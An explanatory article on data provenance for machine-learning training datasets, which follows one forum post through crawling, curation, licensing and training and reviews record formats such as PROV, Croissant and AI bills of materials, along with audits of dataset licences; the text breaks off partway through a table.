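# Data provenance and accountability for machine-learning training datasets

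## What a training dataset is made of, and how its origins get lost

A training dataset is the set of examples a machine-learning model learns from. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from text, while image generators learn from pictures with captions. Data provenance is the record of where those examples came from, who gathered and altered them, and what permissions came with them. The people who train large models seldom create the examples themselves. They take them from websites, books, archives and other people's datasets, and the record of their origins tends to lose detail each time the data changes hands.

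People could keep track of where the examples in a small dataset came from. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, a study of copyright in generative AI by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), notes that researchers know the origin of every example in MNIST, a 1999 set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Today's datasets are far larger. LAION-5B, an image dataset from the German non-profit LAION, has billions of examples. FineWeb, a text dataset from the company Hugging Face, contains more text than anyone could read. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of provenance research by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), puts it at 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

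The developers who train models use data at two main stages. Pretraining data is a huge, general collection, mostly web pages, from which a model first learns language and facts. Fine-tuning data comes afterwards and is much smaller. It might contain questions with good answers, or pairs of replies that people have ranked. Synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote, can be used at either stage. "Pretraining" and "fine-tuning" describe how someone uses a dataset, and the same dataset may pretrain one model and fine-tune another, as Hohensinner and colleagues note. Its publisher often cannot know which way others will use it.

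### One forum post, from upload to model

Suppose Ana, a birdwatcher, photographs a kingfisher and posts the picture on a hobby forum, with three paragraphs on where to look for the bird. The forum is the source, the place from which others will take the material. (A source can also be a person, an archive or a model.) Ana is a rights holder because she has a legal claim over the material, in this case copyright. The forum's conditions are the source terms.

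Reddit's user agreement, which took effect in September 2024, is a real example of source terms. Users keep ownership of what they post, but they give Reddit a permanent licence that it can pass on to other companies and that expressly covers training AI models. Users also promise that they hold all the rights they are granting. If Ana's brother took the photograph, a promise like that is false, and nobody who later receives the photograph can easily tell. The agreement also lets Reddit remove the metadata from a post, and users give up any claim to attribution. The contract therefore allows information about a post's origin to be lost before anyone has thought of building a dataset.

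Ana's camera file holds more information than her post does. A photograph can carry embedded fields for the creator's name, a copyright note, a description, the date and the place. IPTC, which maintains the main metadata standard for press photographs, tested what happens to these fields on upload. Its *Photo Metadata Research* shows that some social media sites strip the copyright note and the creator's name while others keep them. In the 2019 test, Facebook kept a few rights-related fields in two of the formats and removed the other fields in both. News publishers also have trouble keeping this information, so in 2026 IPTC launched a monthly check on whether more than 500 of them, in 122 countries, keep credits and rights information in their pictures.

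Next, a program called a crawler follows links and saves the pages it finds. The best-known crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit with a free public archive of the web. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times put Common Crawl's share of the training data for GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, at 60%, according to Search Engine Land. Common Crawl collects about three billion pages in each round. Its crawler follows robots.txt, a small file in which a site's operator lists the pages that automated visitors may fetch. A site's terms can add restrictions that are not in this file. Reddit, for instance, allows crawling within the limits of its robots.txt but forbids scraping (bulk copying by software) without written consent, and a program that reads only robots.txt will miss the distinction. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Common Crawl says users must respect the terms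 of every site in the archive, which nobody could do by hand for three billion pages.

How much of Ana's page survives now depends on the file format. Common Crawl publishes each crawl in three versions, according to its *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024). WARC files hold the server's full response, including the page's code, so they keep Ana's username, the date of her post and the link to the forum's terms. WAT files hold metadata and links. WET files hold only the body text. Ana's username may survive there, but without the page's code, nothing marks it as the author's. Hugging Face reports that a large number of datasets start from the WET files.

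If Ana deletes her post a week later, the archive still has it. Common Crawl describes its WARC files as "immutable once written". The Atlantic reported that some articles also remained available after their publishers had asked for removal. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denied misleading anyone and told Search Engine Land that the removal process "reflects the technical design of our dataset".

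A curator then selects, cleans and publishes the data. FineWeb is a fairly careful case, since Hugging Face re-extracted the text from the full WARC pages. Its *FineWeb Datasheet* lists nine fields for each page: the text, an identifier, the crawl name, the web address, the crawl date, the archive file path, the language, a language confidence score, and a token count. A reader could trace the sample entry, a remark about a peanut cream from a recipe site, to the exact archive file. The dataset has no field for the author or the site's terms.

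Curators also remove duplicates, which can make the record wrong even if every field is kept. Suppose another site has copied Ana's post. Hugging Face's software compares short runs of words, and with the settings it chose, two texts that are 75% alike have a 77% chance of counting as duplicates, rising to 98.8% for texts that are 85% alike. The software doesn't check who wrote a text, so the surviving copy may be the one with the wrong address. Ana's page may also appear in the published dataset several times, because Hugging Face removed duplicates within each crawl separately. It tried keeping one document per web address across all crawls, which cut the remaining tokens by 71.5%, but dropped the idea because models trained on the result did worse. Anyone who wants to remove Ana's page therefore has to find every copy.

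Labelling adds a new origin to the record. For an educational subset of FineWeb, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 model score web extracts out of five for their teaching value, trained a classifier on the scores, and found that keeping pages that scored at least three worked best. Whether Ana's paragraphs are included therefore depends on how a model scores them. A complete record would name Llama 3 and include the instructions it was given, both of which Hugging Face published. Many labels come from paid workers instead, and for those a complete record would include who the workers were and what the curator told them to do.

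Meanwhile, the photograph has gone into CommonPool, an image dataset of 12.8 billion samples. The dataset consists of web addresses and captions, and developers download the pictures themselves. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a privacy audit, describes a downloaded sample as a caption, an address, an image and whatever metadata the file still carries. The sample doesn't include Ana's three paragraphs, her username or the forum's terms. It might include her objection if she wrote one into the picture or the file. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) estimates, scaling up from a smaller sample, that about 122 million English-language samples in CommonPool show signs of a copyright notice. Nearly nine in ten of the samples it found carry the notice in the embedded metadata, and the rest have it only in the caption or in text visible inside the image. The three kinds overlap very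 little, so a curator who reads only the captions will miss most of the notices. Watermarks are even harder to find, because standard detectors do worse on web images than on their usual test sets, partly because they mistake any lettering in a picture for a watermark.

When a curator releases a dataset, they attach a dataset licence, which sets the conditions for using the dataset as a whole. Hugging Face published FineWeb under an open licence that requires attribution, and its use is also subject to Common Crawl's terms. A dataset licence does not settle the legal status of the individual works in the dataset. LAION released LAION-5B under a Creative Commons licence, but Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann find it unclear whether LAION had the rights to license all the images it linked to.

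Other people then repackage the dataset. A collection bundles several datasets, often under a new licence. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) complain in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that users treat popular collections as single objects and overlook the chain of scraping, annotation and relicensing behind them. They found that more than 70% of popular datasets on the main hosting sites had no stated licence. Chains of reuse can be long. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started from 83 widely used fine-tuning datasets. They had AI agents read the accompanying papers, code pages and blog posts to identify each dataset's sources, then do the same for those sources. The resulting network had 430 datasets and 971 links. In one of the original 83, open-instruct-v1, 46% of the entries were redundant because the same upstream dataset had entered by more than one route.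 The agents could not find undocumented links, so there are probably more than the study counted.

Along this chain, a curator may use a model to turn Ana's paragraphs into a question and answer about kingfishers. The new text shares few phrases with hers, so a search for her wording will not find it. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that synthetic data adds a second layer of unknown sources, because the new dataset also draws on the training data of the model that generated it, which that model's makers may never have disclosed.

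Finally, a developer trains a model on the dataset, often at a different organisation from the one that curated it. Stability AI, for example, trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on datasets from LAION. Training turns the examples into numerical weights, which by default contain no links back to them.

### Following the data, and answering for it

Traceability is the ability to follow data back to its source and forward to everything people have built from it. FineWeb makes much of the backward tracing possible, since a user can get from an entry in the dataset to Ana's page. But Ana cannot start from her post and find out which datasets and models now contain it, because none of the nine fields records where the text went next and no one along the chain has to tell her.

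Accountability requires not just a record but an identifiable party that must explain its decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. Ana's post has passed through a platform, an archive, one or more curators and a developer. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann call this a very good example of the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who is responsible. Responsibility is even harder to assign because each party passes the question of permission to somebody else. Reddit relies on the user's promise to hold the rights, Common Crawl tells its users to respect the sites' terms, and Hugging Face refers its own users to Common Crawl's terms.

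Provenance is also separate from legality and quality. The research group EleutherAI published a datasheet for the Pile, its text dataset for training language models. A datasheet answers a standard list of questions about how a dataset came about. The Pile contained 108 gigabytes of Books3, a set of books from a file-sharing site, and Books3 became central to a copyright suit against Meta. Documenting the dataset did not make the books lawful to use. Documentation doesn't guarantee quality either. Hugging Face acknowledges in its datasheet for FineWeb that a significant number of toxic documents remain. A dataset with no records may still be lawful and good, though an outsider would struggle to establish either.

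### Why people want the record, and why others would rather not keep it

The most obvious use of provenance is to show a right to use the data. Mahari and colleagues cite WizardCoder, a programming model that its makers licensed for commercial use although they had trained it on OpenAI output that could not be used commercially. A developer who builds a product on such a model takes on an undisclosed risk.

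Provenance also helps people find and remove harmful items. In December 2023, LAION-5B was found to contain links to child abuse imagery. MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* traces this and several other incidents to poorly understood data. A curator can delete the links from the original dataset, but removing them from copies and derived datasets requires knowing where those are.

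Researchers want provenance records so they can detect bias and contamination. If a model shows a prejudice, provenance can help them trace it to a particular part of the training data. Contamination means that questions from a benchmark, a standard exam for models, have got into the training data, so a good score may reflect memorization. Li and colleagues found traces of contamination in 19 datasets. The worst case they highlight is Caco-1.3M, which contained 38% of the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math. The benchmark came in through upstream datasets and was never added by Caco-1.3M's makers themselves.

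Ana may simply want her post removed. European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances, but according to Hohensinner and colleagues, there is still no general method for erasing one person's data from a trained model. An objection is therefore much more useful before training than after, and to object in time she has to know that her post is in the dataset.

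Curators and developers have reasons not to disclose where their data came from. The one they can give most comfortably is scale, but it is only partly convincing. FineWeb keeps a web address for every page, and the more recent *Ultra FineWeb L1* records the address, archive record, date and source file for each text, so recording the origins of billions of pages is evidently feasible. Finding out who holds the rights in each page, and on what terms, is expensive because it takes human judgement and sometimes a lawyer, and it earns the curator nothing.

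Trade secrecy applies mostly to developers. The choice and mixture of data help make one model better than another. Hohensinner and colleagues attribute the major companies' silence to business goals and the fear of losing know-how to competitors.

Mahari and colleagues count fear of lawsuits, along with scale, among the main reasons documentation has declined. Two complaints from 2023 show why a cautious lawyer might advise against disclosure. Authors who sued OpenAI alleged that it had trained on pirated books, but they had to argue from circumstantial evidence because OpenAI had not made its datasets public. The authors who sued Meta could point to the Pile, whose makers had publicly stated that it contained Books3.

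## Recording where data came from and where it went

A user of FineWeb can find out that an entry came from Ana's page, but Ana cannot tell from her page that FineWeb includes it. *Towards Traceability in Data Ecosystems using a Bill of Materials Model* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) applies food companies' terms for these two directions to data. Tracing means working backwards from a product to its origins, as when a supermarket follows a bag of spinach to the farm and the batch. Tracking means working forwards, from the batch to every other bag that contains some of it.

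Barclay and colleagues warn that a system can be good at tracing data in one direction, back to its sources or forward to its uses, and bad at the other. This happens because different people have the information at different times. A curator who finishes a dataset knows what went into it and can record that beside the data, but the people who run the forum that hosts Ana's post don't know who will copy it next year. Somebody has to add the forward link later, either by reporting each reuse to the source or by gathering the backward links of many datasets into one index and reading them in reverse. The network of 430 fine-tuning datasets that Li and colleagues pieced together could serve as such an index, though only for whole datasets.

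Failures in tracking are also harder to notice than failures in tracing. Someone tracing data back to its source knows when they can go no further, but an incomplete list of the data's uses looks the same as a complete one.

### A parts list for data

Barclay and colleagues base their proposed model on the bill of materials, a manufacturer's list of the parts in a product. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) finds the earliest examples in weapons drawings from the First World War. In the 1960s, IBM built software to keep such a list for the Apollo programme, which had millions of parts.

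A bill for data has three kinds of entry:

- A data source is any data that goes into a step or comes out of it. This is broader than a source in the sense of Ana's forum, because it includes datasets made along the way.
- An artifact is anything else that matters to the step, such as software, a trained model, a licence, a policy document or a list of staff.
- An assembly is the step itself, which turns inputs into an output.

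Suppose a team labels bird photographs and trains a model to recognise species. The labelling assembly takes in the photographs and a list of the labellers, and outputs a labelled dataset. The training assembly takes in that dataset and the training settings, and outputs a model. Another team can then enter the model as an artifact in its own bill, so the chain of records can continue across organisations.

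Licences and staff lists are useful entries in a dataset's parts list. In a companion paper, *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment*, Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2019) warn that licence terms easily become "detached" from data when people make new assets out of it. Listing the licence in the same assembly as the data keeps the two together. If one person's labels turn out to be careless, the staff list helps others find the rest of that person's work.

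A bill of materials lists only the kinds of component, so manufacturers also keep a bill of lots, which records the actual components in one finished item. In the companion paper's example, the bill of materials lists six M6 bolts, and the bill of lots records which batch the bolts in a particular assembly came from.

The difference matters more for data than for bolts. Barclay and colleagues give the example of a program that rates traffic at Hyde Park Corner in London. Its bill of materials includes the web address of a live traffic camera, a model that judges congestion, and a score. The camera's address stays the same, but its picture keeps changing. The program therefore opens a new bill of lots each time it runs, with a "shadow" entry for every data source and artifact, and records what it received and produced. A shadow entry can point to a saved copy of the picture, but saving one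 is optional. Without a copy, the entry shows that there was a picture but not what was in it.

Image datasets made up of web addresses, such as CommonPool, have the same problem on a much larger scale. Suppose two developers download the pictures for the same version a month apart, and Ana deletes her photograph in between. Only the first developer will have her photograph, but their bills of materials will be identical, so telling their copies apart requires a bill of lots.

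Barclay and colleagues built a pilot system, dataBoM, and illustrated it with the traffic program. They presented a clear design and a demonstration, but did not measure whether people found errors or origins any faster with the system. The researcher also has to do most of the work, declaring the components in advance and adding code that fills in the bill of lots on every run.

### Entities, activities and agents

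Organisations that want to exchange such records need a shared vocabulary. The most widely used one is *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *PROV-DM* has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a photograph or a dataset. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

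If a curator's program crops Ana's photograph, the record has two entities (the original and the crop), one activity (the cropping) and two agents (the program and the curator). Links between them record that the cropping used the original and generated the crop, that the crop derives from the original, and that the program acted on the curator's behalf. The last link helps with accountability because, under PROV, whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the result. W3C gives the example of a student who publishes a web page for a university department, where it matters that the department gave the instruction even if it doesn't matter which student carried it out.

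An entity in PROV has some fixed aspects, so a thing that changes can become several entities. W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car after the drive to Cambridge as two entities. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of a dataset are likewise separate entities, as are the original and edited versions of Ana's post.

Derivation is the subtlest part of the model. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painting session used that paint, but one would not normally say that the painting derives from it. W3C lets whoever keeps the record judge when a derivation exists. Curators also discard much of the data they use. One who filters a million pictures down to 300,000 has used all of them, and a record that covers only the two datasets will not show whether Ana's picture was among those kept.

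### Hashes, versions and manifests

People also need to be sure that they are talking about the same file, which they can check by comparing content hashes. A content hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's bytes. With the common method SHA-256, it is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing a single pixel of an image gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

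A version number is weaker evidence than a hash because the curator chooses the number. A careless curator can replace a file and leave the number unchanged. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which defines a format for describing datasets, therefore strongly recommends recording hashes along with version numbers, so that users can check their downloads against the description.

A manifest is a list of everything in a version of a dataset, usually with a hash for each file. A user can compare two manifests to see what the curator added, removed or changed. The level of detail depends on how the data is divided into files. If a curator packs 100,000 pictures into one archive file and hashes only the archive, removing Ana's picture changes the hash, but the new hash doesn't show which picture was removed.

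Some datasets are updated continually. MLCommons describes a collection of share prices with one file per year. The curator can publish hashes for past years' files but should wait until the year ends to publish one for the current file, and need not change the version number when new prices are added. A developer who records only the version number will not be able to reconstruct what a model trained on. They also need the date or, better, a saved copy of the data.

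### Formats that software can read

Datasheets are for people to read. Several newer formats hold some of the same information in a form that software can search and check.

Croissant is a metadata format from MLCommons, an engineering consortium. A Croissant file sits alongside the data, which can stay in its existing format. *Croissant* (2024), the paper introducing the format, calls this a "superimposed metadata layer". The curator must fill in the dataset's name, description, licence, web address, creators and publication date, and describe its files. Version numbers, hashes and provenance are optional.

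Version 1.1, published in January 2026, adopts the PROV vocabulary and lets curators attach provenance at several levels. MLCommons gives an example of each:

- For a whole dataset, the curator can record that ImageNet-C derives from the image dataset ImageNet, through a step that deliberately corrupted the pictures.
- For a single file, they can name the crawl that produced it, when the crawl ended and who ran it.
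- For one column of a table, they can record that a named program wrote all the labels.
- For a single value, they can name the person who chose that label, and even give the person's age and gender.

The finest level would be the most useful to Ana, but it also creates a new store of personal data about the workers.

Croissant metadata is widespread. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with it, and the Open Data Institute, which helped write version 1.1, counts over 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. Neither figure is good evidence that these datasets record their provenance. MLCommons gave its count when it announced version 1.1, so most of those datasets must have got their metadata before the new fields existed. Hosting sites can also generate a Croissant file automatically from a dataset's existing description, and software can't infer a source that the curator never wrote down. The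 best sign of uptake is that Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1, since many text datasets start from its archive.

SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for software bills of materials, which list the components in a program. Modern programs contain many components written by other people, and users often don't know which ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Log4Shell flaw of December 2021 was in a hidden component of more than 10 million software projects. Finding the affected projects meant tracing which ones contained that component. CycloneDX added fields for models and data in June 2023, and SPDX did the same in 2024.

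A CycloneDX bill usually describes a model and points to its datasets. The *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published by OWASP, the software-security foundation behind the format, recommends giving each dataset its own entry, with an identifier that includes a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of an online repository. In the guide's example, a medical model points to the state of the dataset UltraFeedback whose hash begins 40b4365, so the record still identifies that version if UltraFeedback is later edited. The bill can also list a private dataset by an address that only the company's staff can open, in which case outsiders learn little more than that the dataset exists.

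SPDX can record a dataset's name, version, sources, licence and statistical properties. The most distinctive rule in its *Dataset* profile is that each dataset must have exactly one declared licence and exactly one concluded licence. The declared licence is the one the publisher states, and the concluded licence is the one that whoever wrote the bill of materials believes applies after looking into it. The two can differ, but both cover the dataset as a whole, and there is no separate licence field for a single item such as Ana's photograph.

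There is less evidence on how much people use these bills for AI, and it comes from an organisation with an interest in promoting them. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) acknowledges that adoption has been slow and that many AI bills are incomplete or inaccurate. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary minimum list of contents for an AI bill of materials. According to Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems*, the part on datasets covers provenance, sensitivity, licensing and the tools used to make or change the data. For models, the group suggests recording the predecessor model and any "known derivative models". Requests for such forward links are rare. According to TechInformed, as of 2025 no law or binding policy required American federal agencies to obtain even an ordinary software bill from their suppliers.

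### Removing one photograph

Suppose Ana asks for her kingfisher picture to be removed everywhere it has been used. A curator collected pictures from her forum into a dataset, BirdWeb, which has had two versions. A second curator cropped BirdWeb's pictures, merged them with others and published the result as WildCrops. A developer trained a model on WildCrops, and another company fine-tuned that model. To find every use of her picture, Ana needs records from both curators, the developer and the company that fine-tuned the model.

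| Who keeps it | Record | What Ana can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| BirdWeb's curator | For every version, a manifest with each picture's address and hash | Her picture, in versions 1.0 and 1.1 |
| BirdWeb's curator, or a public index | A list of datasets built on BirdWeb | WildCrops |
| WildCrops' curator | For each new item, the BirdWeb item it came from | Two crops of her picture, with new hashes |
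| The developer | A bill of lots for each training run | The model that trained on those crops |
| The company that fine-tuned the model | A bill of materials with the exact parent model | The fine-tuned model |

With these records, BirdWeb's curator can publish a version 1.2 without the picture and send the picture's identifier to WildCrops' curator. That curator can then look up the two crops and tell the developer, without anyone having to look through millions of photographs.

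PASS, a dataset of images without people, shows how items can be linked across datasets. Its images come from the larger collection YFCC-100M. In the description that MLCommons uses as an example, each image's file name is a hash computed from YFCC-100M. Somebody who wants a YFCC-100M picture removed can therefore search for the same hash in PASS. This works even if a later user resizes the picture, because resizing doesn't change the file name, whereas a hash computed from the resized file would not match.

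If WildCrops' curator kept only the line "derived from BirdWeb 1.1, low-quality images removed", Ana can still find out that WildCrops exists and that its source dataset included her photograph. But she can't tell whether her photograph was used in WildCrops, because the item-level records that would let her trace it end at BirdWeb 1.1. Even a perfect list of the WildCrops items in each of the developer's training runs won't help, since nothing connects those items to her photograph.

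The curator of WildCrops can try to fill the gap by searching the pictures themselves. An exact hash will not match a cropped copy, so the search has to use software that finds similar images, which will miss some copies and flag some kingfisher photographs taken by other people. Somebody must also still have the files. If WildCrops was only a list of web addresses and the pictures are no longer online, the most anyone can tell Ana is that her photograph may have been used. The developer must then decide, without conclusive records, whether to treat the model as affected.

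### False entries and tangled histories

Everyone in this example told the truth. A hash proves that a file has not changed since somebody computed the hash, but it can't show whether the file's stated origin is true. If Ana's brother took the photograph and the dataset credits Ana, the hash will still match. Digital signatures have a similar limit. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes a signature as assurance that the named person signed the information and that nobody has modified it since, so signed information can still be wrong. A hash of a dataset also doesn't show that a model was trained on it, which would take a separate cryptographic proof of training.

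Even experts can easily make mistakes when recording provenance. In the medical example from OWASP CycloneDX, the two datasets have different identifiers but are both named "UltraFeed-back dataset", although one is a different dataset from the company Snorkel AI. MLCommons introduces one of its examples as a permission for general research, but the code beneath it encodes a permission for health and medical use. These errors are harmless in a manual, but in a live record, a program checking permissions would act on the wrong code because the entry is well formed.

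Several researchers have proposed keeping provenance records on a blockchain, a shared ledger copied across many computers that no single party can change unnoticed. *Blockchain-Enabled Accountability in Data Supply Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for datasets. Each participant registers an identity. A curator then records a dataset's identifier, version, licence, parent datasets and processing history on the ledger, along with a path to the data, which stays in the curator's own storage. If a user finds an error, the curator publishes a corrected version and adds an entry explaining the correction.

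Such a ledger preserves false entries as well as true ones, but it proves who made each entry and when, so a curator who claimed a clean source cannot later deny having done so. That proof would be useful in a dispute between companies that don't trust each other. It is much less useful inside one organisation, where an ordinary database with a log of changes provides most of the same benefit. The permanence that stops a curator from hiding a lie can also harm Ana, because nobody can remove her name if an entry includes it.

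The ledger is also slow. In the prototype that Liu and colleagues tested on a local network, users could look up about 27 records a second, but the rate of new entries fell from 6.5 a second to about one. That is plenty for recording whole datasets, as they intended. At one entry a second, recording each of CommonPool's 12.8 billion samples separately would take about 400 years. A curator can avoid this by entering only the hash of a manifest, but then someone has to keep the manifest safe elsewhere.

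Ordinary data processing also makes provenance harder to trace, because it gives items several parents or several children. The companion paper by Barclay and colleagues describes a London traffic dataset whose makers cropped logos out of the source pictures and then flipped copies of some images to get more examples. One photograph became several items, each with a different hash and no logo to show its origin. Deduplication reduces several copies to one. If the surviving copy of Ana's picture is the one from another site, a search for the forum's address finds nothing. PROV can record an item with two parents, but only if the curator keeps a list of the deleted items and what each one matched. Similarly, Liu and colleagues treat a merged dataset with a new identifier as a new dataset, so the old identifiers lead to it only if someone has recorded the parents.

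It is harder to decide how far back to trace the derivation of synthetic data. Suppose a model trained on Ana's kingfisher and billions of other pictures writes a caption for a photograph of a train. If that caption counts as derived from the kingfisher, then every caption the model writes derives from everything in its training data, and the record becomes useless for finding anything. The practical choice is to stop at the model and record its name and version, the instructions, and whatever text or picture the curator supplied. This preserves the connection when a curator has a model rewrite Ana's paragraphs, but omits any fainter influence.

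Keeping these records takes resources, but storage is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for all of CommonPool would take up about 410 gigabytes, which fits on a single cheap disk. Addresses and processing histories would add to that, and a new list for every version and training run would multiply it, but the pictures would still take up far more space.

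Labour is the bigger burden. In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) say that developers make little use of provenance tools because the records are bulky and hard to visualise, the tools take work to fit into existing code, and the benefit comes late, if developers notice it at all. They add that people preparing datasets often make many improvised changes and lose track of them. Their tool, yProv4ML, logs inputs, settings and results in PROV format while a model trains, and they plan to have it save the commands a developer types as well. Automatic logging removes much of the drudgery for one team on its own machines, but it doesn't help when a dataset arrives from elsewhere with its history already missing. A curator who keeps the link back to Ana's photograph mostly saves work for other people.

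## How permissions pass from a source to a dataset

A developer who finds Ana's photograph in a dataset still has to work out whether they may train on it. That can depend on up to four layers of permission: Ana's copyright, the forum's terms, the curator's licence for the dataset, and the licence of any collection that includes the dataset.

A curator cannot grant rights they lack, so they can license only their own contribution, such as labels or questions. Mahari and colleagues give the example of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Its makers took paragraphs from 539 Wikipedia articles and hired workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. The makers could license the questions, but the rights in the paragraphs stayed with the people who wrote them. Someone who later adds SQuAD to a collection cannot change who holds those rights.

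A curator can attach a licence to a dataset without having the rights holders' permission. Books3, the set of pirated books that became part of the Pile, circulated under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use a piece of software for almost any purpose. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), Books3 contained 196,640 books whose rights holders had granted no such permission.

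### The intersection rule

A cautious developer can treat a use as open only if every layer allows it. If U₁ is the set of uses that one layer allows, U₂ the set that another allows, and so on, then:

U(dataset) = U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ

The sign ∩ means intersection, so a use counts only if it belongs to every set.

Suppose a curator builds a text dataset called BirdNotes from three sources. The first is a field guide that a museum has released for any use with credit. The second is Ana's forum, where the writers allow only non-commercial use and the forum forbids republishing posts in bulk. The third is a set of questions and answers about birds written by a commercial language model, whose terms forbid using its output to build a competing model. The curator publishes BirdNotes under the MIT licence, and someone else adds it to a collection under the Apache licence, which is about as permissive.

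| Layer | Train a research model | Sell a bird-identification app | Sell a general chatbot | Republish the text for free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field guide: museum's licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forum posts: writers' permission | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Forum posts: forum's terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model's answers: model's terms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| BirdNotes: MIT licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
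| Collection: Apache licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every layer together | Yes | No | No | No |

Research is the only use still permitted. Under this rule, the curator should not have published BirdNotes, because the forum forbids republication. A developer who reads only the collection's Apache licence would think all four uses were permitted.

The table also helps a developer decide what to remove. Without the forum posts, they could sell the app and republish the text, though they still couldn't sell the chatbot. Removing the model's answers instead would achieve nothing, because the forum posts alone rule out both products.

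Permitted uses shrink with each layer, and duties accumulate. For example, anyone who uses the field guide must still credit the museum. Duties can also conflict. A share-alike clause requires anyone who adapts a work to release the result under the same licence, so a curator who merges two datasets with incompatible share-alike licences cannot obey both. Mahari and colleagues found that curators often replace share-alike terms with stricter or looser ones.

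Software can apply the rule. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype called LicenseRec, which lists the licences compatible with each component of a program and keeps only those that appear on every list. LicenseRec could suggest at least one suitable licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in the applications they examined. In most cases, then, the developer had chosen the wrong licence and could have fixed the conflict by changing it.

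Permissions are harder to determine when a layer has no licence. Jewitt and colleagues treat a missing licence as a refusal, since copyright leaves all rights with the owner by default. Mahari and colleagues argue that a curator who publishes a dataset without a licence has imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat it as open to commercial use, depending on the country and how much risk they accept. The first reading is safer, but it excludes the many datasets that have no stated licence.

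Developers don't always apply the same caution to all their data. OpenGPT-X, a project to build language models for European languages, asked a list of questions about every existing dataset, including whether its licence allowed commercial use. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (Brandizzi, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2024) reports that one wrong answer was enough to exclude a dataset. But the project selected its Common Crawl data only by date and language. It therefore checked licences that curators had stated and didn't check the terms of web pages, which it would have had to look up site by site.

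### Where the rule is stricter than the law

The intersection rule is a way to manage risk, and it can be stricter than the law because copyright exceptions allow some uses without a licence. The main American exception is fair use. Courts decide it case by case and have reached different results on AI training. The European Union has no fair-use provision but allows data mining under certain conditions, such as lawful access to the material. A developer covered by an exception does not need Ana's permission under copyright law but may still be breaking a contract with her forum.

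Mahari and colleagues expect fair use to be a weaker defence for fine-tuning datasets than for scraped web pages. Fair use depends partly on whether the new use serves the same purpose as the original. Ana wrote about kingfishers for other birdwatchers, whereas SQuAD's creators made it for machine learning, which is also what a developer would use it for.

Whether curators can enforce their licences is also disputed. A licence depends on copyright, and a curator who only gathered other people's text may own very little of it, although European law gives database makers some separate rights. Many common licences set conditions for "derivative works", and it is unclear whether a trained model is one.

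A model's terms of use raise a different problem because they are a contract. OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models, but someone who downloads a dataset of ChatGPT answers may never have agreed to those terms. OpenAI would find it harder to pursue that person than the curator who generated the answers, though it might try other claims, such as unfair competition. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) leave the question of enforceability open, but they think developers should consider the licences because a dataset's creators may understand best how sensitive the data is.

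### The first audits

The intersection rule produces wrong results when the labels are wrong. In 2023, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* reported possible licence violations by machine-learning systems. The same year, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI and legal researchers, published a much larger audit.

Mahari and colleagues examined 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections that developers use for fine-tuning. For each dataset, they gathered every licence statement they could find in its paper and on the code-sharing site GitHub, the research index Papers with Code, and Hugging Face. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had applied to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. They sorted the results by whether the licence allowed commercial use, required attribution or had a share-alike clause. If a dataset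 had several licences, they recorded the strictest condition.

About 70% of the datasets had no stated licence on the three sites. After the researchers read the original documents, that share fell to about 30%. Many datasets therefore had a licence that the site where people downloaded them did not list.

They also reported that 66% of the Hugging Face labels were in a different category from the licence the author had chosen. The detailed counts show that about three-quarters of these mismatches were missing labels rather than false ones. The more worrying mismatches were among the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use. The datasets' authors had restricted 122 of these to non-commercial or academic use, and the researchers could find no data licence for another 164. Only 176 of the labels, or 38%, were right. Contributors had often mistaken a licence for the code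 on GitHub for a licence for the data.

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues extended their audit to 3,916 datasets (3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video). This time they also traced each dataset back to its sources, sometimes through a chain of papers and websites, and recorded the terms of the websites and models it came from. The text datasets were again the kind used after pretraining, so the results do not cover huge web datasets such as FineWeb.

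| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
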